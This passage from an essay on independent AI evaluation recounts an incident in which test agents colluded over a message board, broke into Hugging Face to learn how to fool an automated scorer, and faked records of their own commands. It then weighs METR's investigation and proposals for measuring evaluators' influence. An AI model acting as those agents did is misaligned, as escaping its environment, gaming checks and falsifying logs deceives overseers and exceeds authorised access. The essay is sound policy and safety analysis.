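About 1,200 agents that were meant to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

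The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR examined contained at least one faked command, though all the fakes METR found were small experiments. Most agents knew that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), instead describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, though it also discusses their worries about the scorer. Hiding the answers better would help a good deal if agents were mainly stealing them, but if they were mainly trying to fool a scorer, it might help more to let them report, without losing marks, that a task is impossible.

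The investigation gave the public a second opinion on the agents' motives but not on the cause. OpenAI reported that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe its systems had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. Nobody outside the company has checked this, because the agreement didn't cover it.

### What followed, and how much of it was METR's doing

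OpenAI locked away the main model, delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs, isolated its test environments more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning. These changes are substantial, and delaying training is expensive, but they are mostly evidence that an embarrassing accident can change what a developer does.

At least one of OpenAI's measures can't have been a response to METR. A reader commenting on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, recalled that OpenAI had announced on 28 July, the day before METR's agreement, that it had deactivated the model and restricted access to it. OpenAI also said it was strengthening its safeguards partly because of the abilities of its upcoming Astra model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that METR and Redwood's assessment "informed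 its own analysis", which is weaker than saying that a finding led to a particular repair.

OpenAI's staff also had a chance to act before any outsider was involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI says that one of its teams noticed the message board in late May, but the people handling the incident on 5 July didn't know what it meant. A warning from an outside evaluator can get lost in the same way unless a particular person has to answer it.

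Other readers of METR's report thought the terms were far too narrow. One argued that nobody should call the investigation independent, because OpenAI had the power to remove material. This goes too far, since METR disclosed the terms and came to its own view of the agents' motives. But METR, while standing by its main conclusions, admitted that it hadn't wanted to discourage developers from inviting investigators in after future accidents, and that this had affected its judgement calls while it was drafting, editing and negotiating what to remove. The admission supports the complaint. It is also better evidence of the pressure on evaluators than the anonymous remarks that politicians and campaigners pass on, because METR made it about its own report.

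The same critic wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The board can demand evidence and doesn't need an airline's permission to publish. It can't order repairs, but the Department of Transportation must reply to its recommendations in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. Under a similar rule for AI, developers could still reject a recommendation, but they would have to do so publicly. This would answer part of Alfour's objection without giving evaluators the power to block a release.

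### The defenders' reply

Supporters of outside evaluation can point to the repairs to ChatGPT Agent as a direct benefit. They can also argue that it informs the public. Torchbearer Community's guide repeats Alfour's criticisms but accepts that much public knowledge about scheming, biological risks and autonomous models exists because evaluators got access and published what they found. Without outside evaluators, the public would have had only the accounts of the two companies involved in the break-in.

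The more ambitious defence is that voluntary testing makes it easier to legislate later. One reader who replied to Alfour pointed out that legislators find it easier to require something that already exists. If capable evaluators have tested models for years, a law needs only to make their work compulsory. Another said that in countries like the United States and Britain, people who want AI regulated have to persuade legislators first, even if that burden is unfair, and that evaluations help them do it.

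Barnes gave the example of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Opponents had worried that its requirements were untried and might expand. She thought they would have found it harder to object if someone could have shown them a completed assessment and its cost. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this, because the bill required very little by the end and powerful companies had still campaigned against it.

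Later events fit Barnes's view fairly well. Illinois passed its audit law in 2026 with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, after both had spent years working with outside evaluators. But public concern about AI had also grown, and the companies may have preferred a mild law to a strict one.

Alfour replies that evaluations draw money and talented people away from campaigning for such laws. That is possible, but he gives no evidence of how many evaluators would otherwise have become campaigners. Many would presumably have worked for developers instead.

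### How to tell influence from coincidence

A dated record of the developer's plans would help most in showing whether an evaluation changed them. Before an evaluator reports its results, the developer could write down its planned release date and safeguards and give the document to a neutral party. If the developer then postponed the release by three weeks and added a filter, readers could compare the decision with the plan. Without such a record, a developer can credit any change to outside advice, or claim it already intended to do what the evaluator advised.

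Repeating the same test after a change would show whether the change worked. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that developers should publish results from before and after they add safeguards, because either result can mislead without the other. Suppose an evaluator's jailbreaks worked 60% of the time on an early version and 5% of the time on the final one. The developer clearly made the model more resistant to those jailbreaks, but it might have done so without the evaluator.

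To find out, the evaluator could report most of its jailbreaks and hold back a few low-risk ones until the second test. If the success rate fell to 5% for the reported jailbreaks but only to 50% for the others, the report probably caused most of the improvement. If both rates fell to 5%, the developer probably made a general improvement, although a good report can also lead to one.

Readers also need to know which recommendations developers reject. Barnes wanted METR to be able to say when a company had rejected its advice. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing detailed findings alongside the developer's response, so that readers can judge whether the response is adequate. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full report to both the company and the body that oversees the evaluators, so that someone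 with access to the confidential parts can hold the company accountable for its repairs. The public would get a statement of the result and of the evaluation's scope and limitations.

None of this would capture the influence a test has before it takes place. A company that knows SecureBio will test its model may improve its biological safeguards beforehand, leaving no adverse finding to count. The researchers in Gujarat could detect such an effect because they had assigned the stricter audits at random and could compare pollution from factories with and without them.

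A government institute could try something similar on a small scale. It could pick half of its test topics at random, announce them to developers months ahead, and then test every topic, announced or not. If safeguards were consistently better on the announced topics, that would mean developers had responded to the prospect of a test. With only half a dozen frontier developers, it might take several rounds of releases to get a clear answer.
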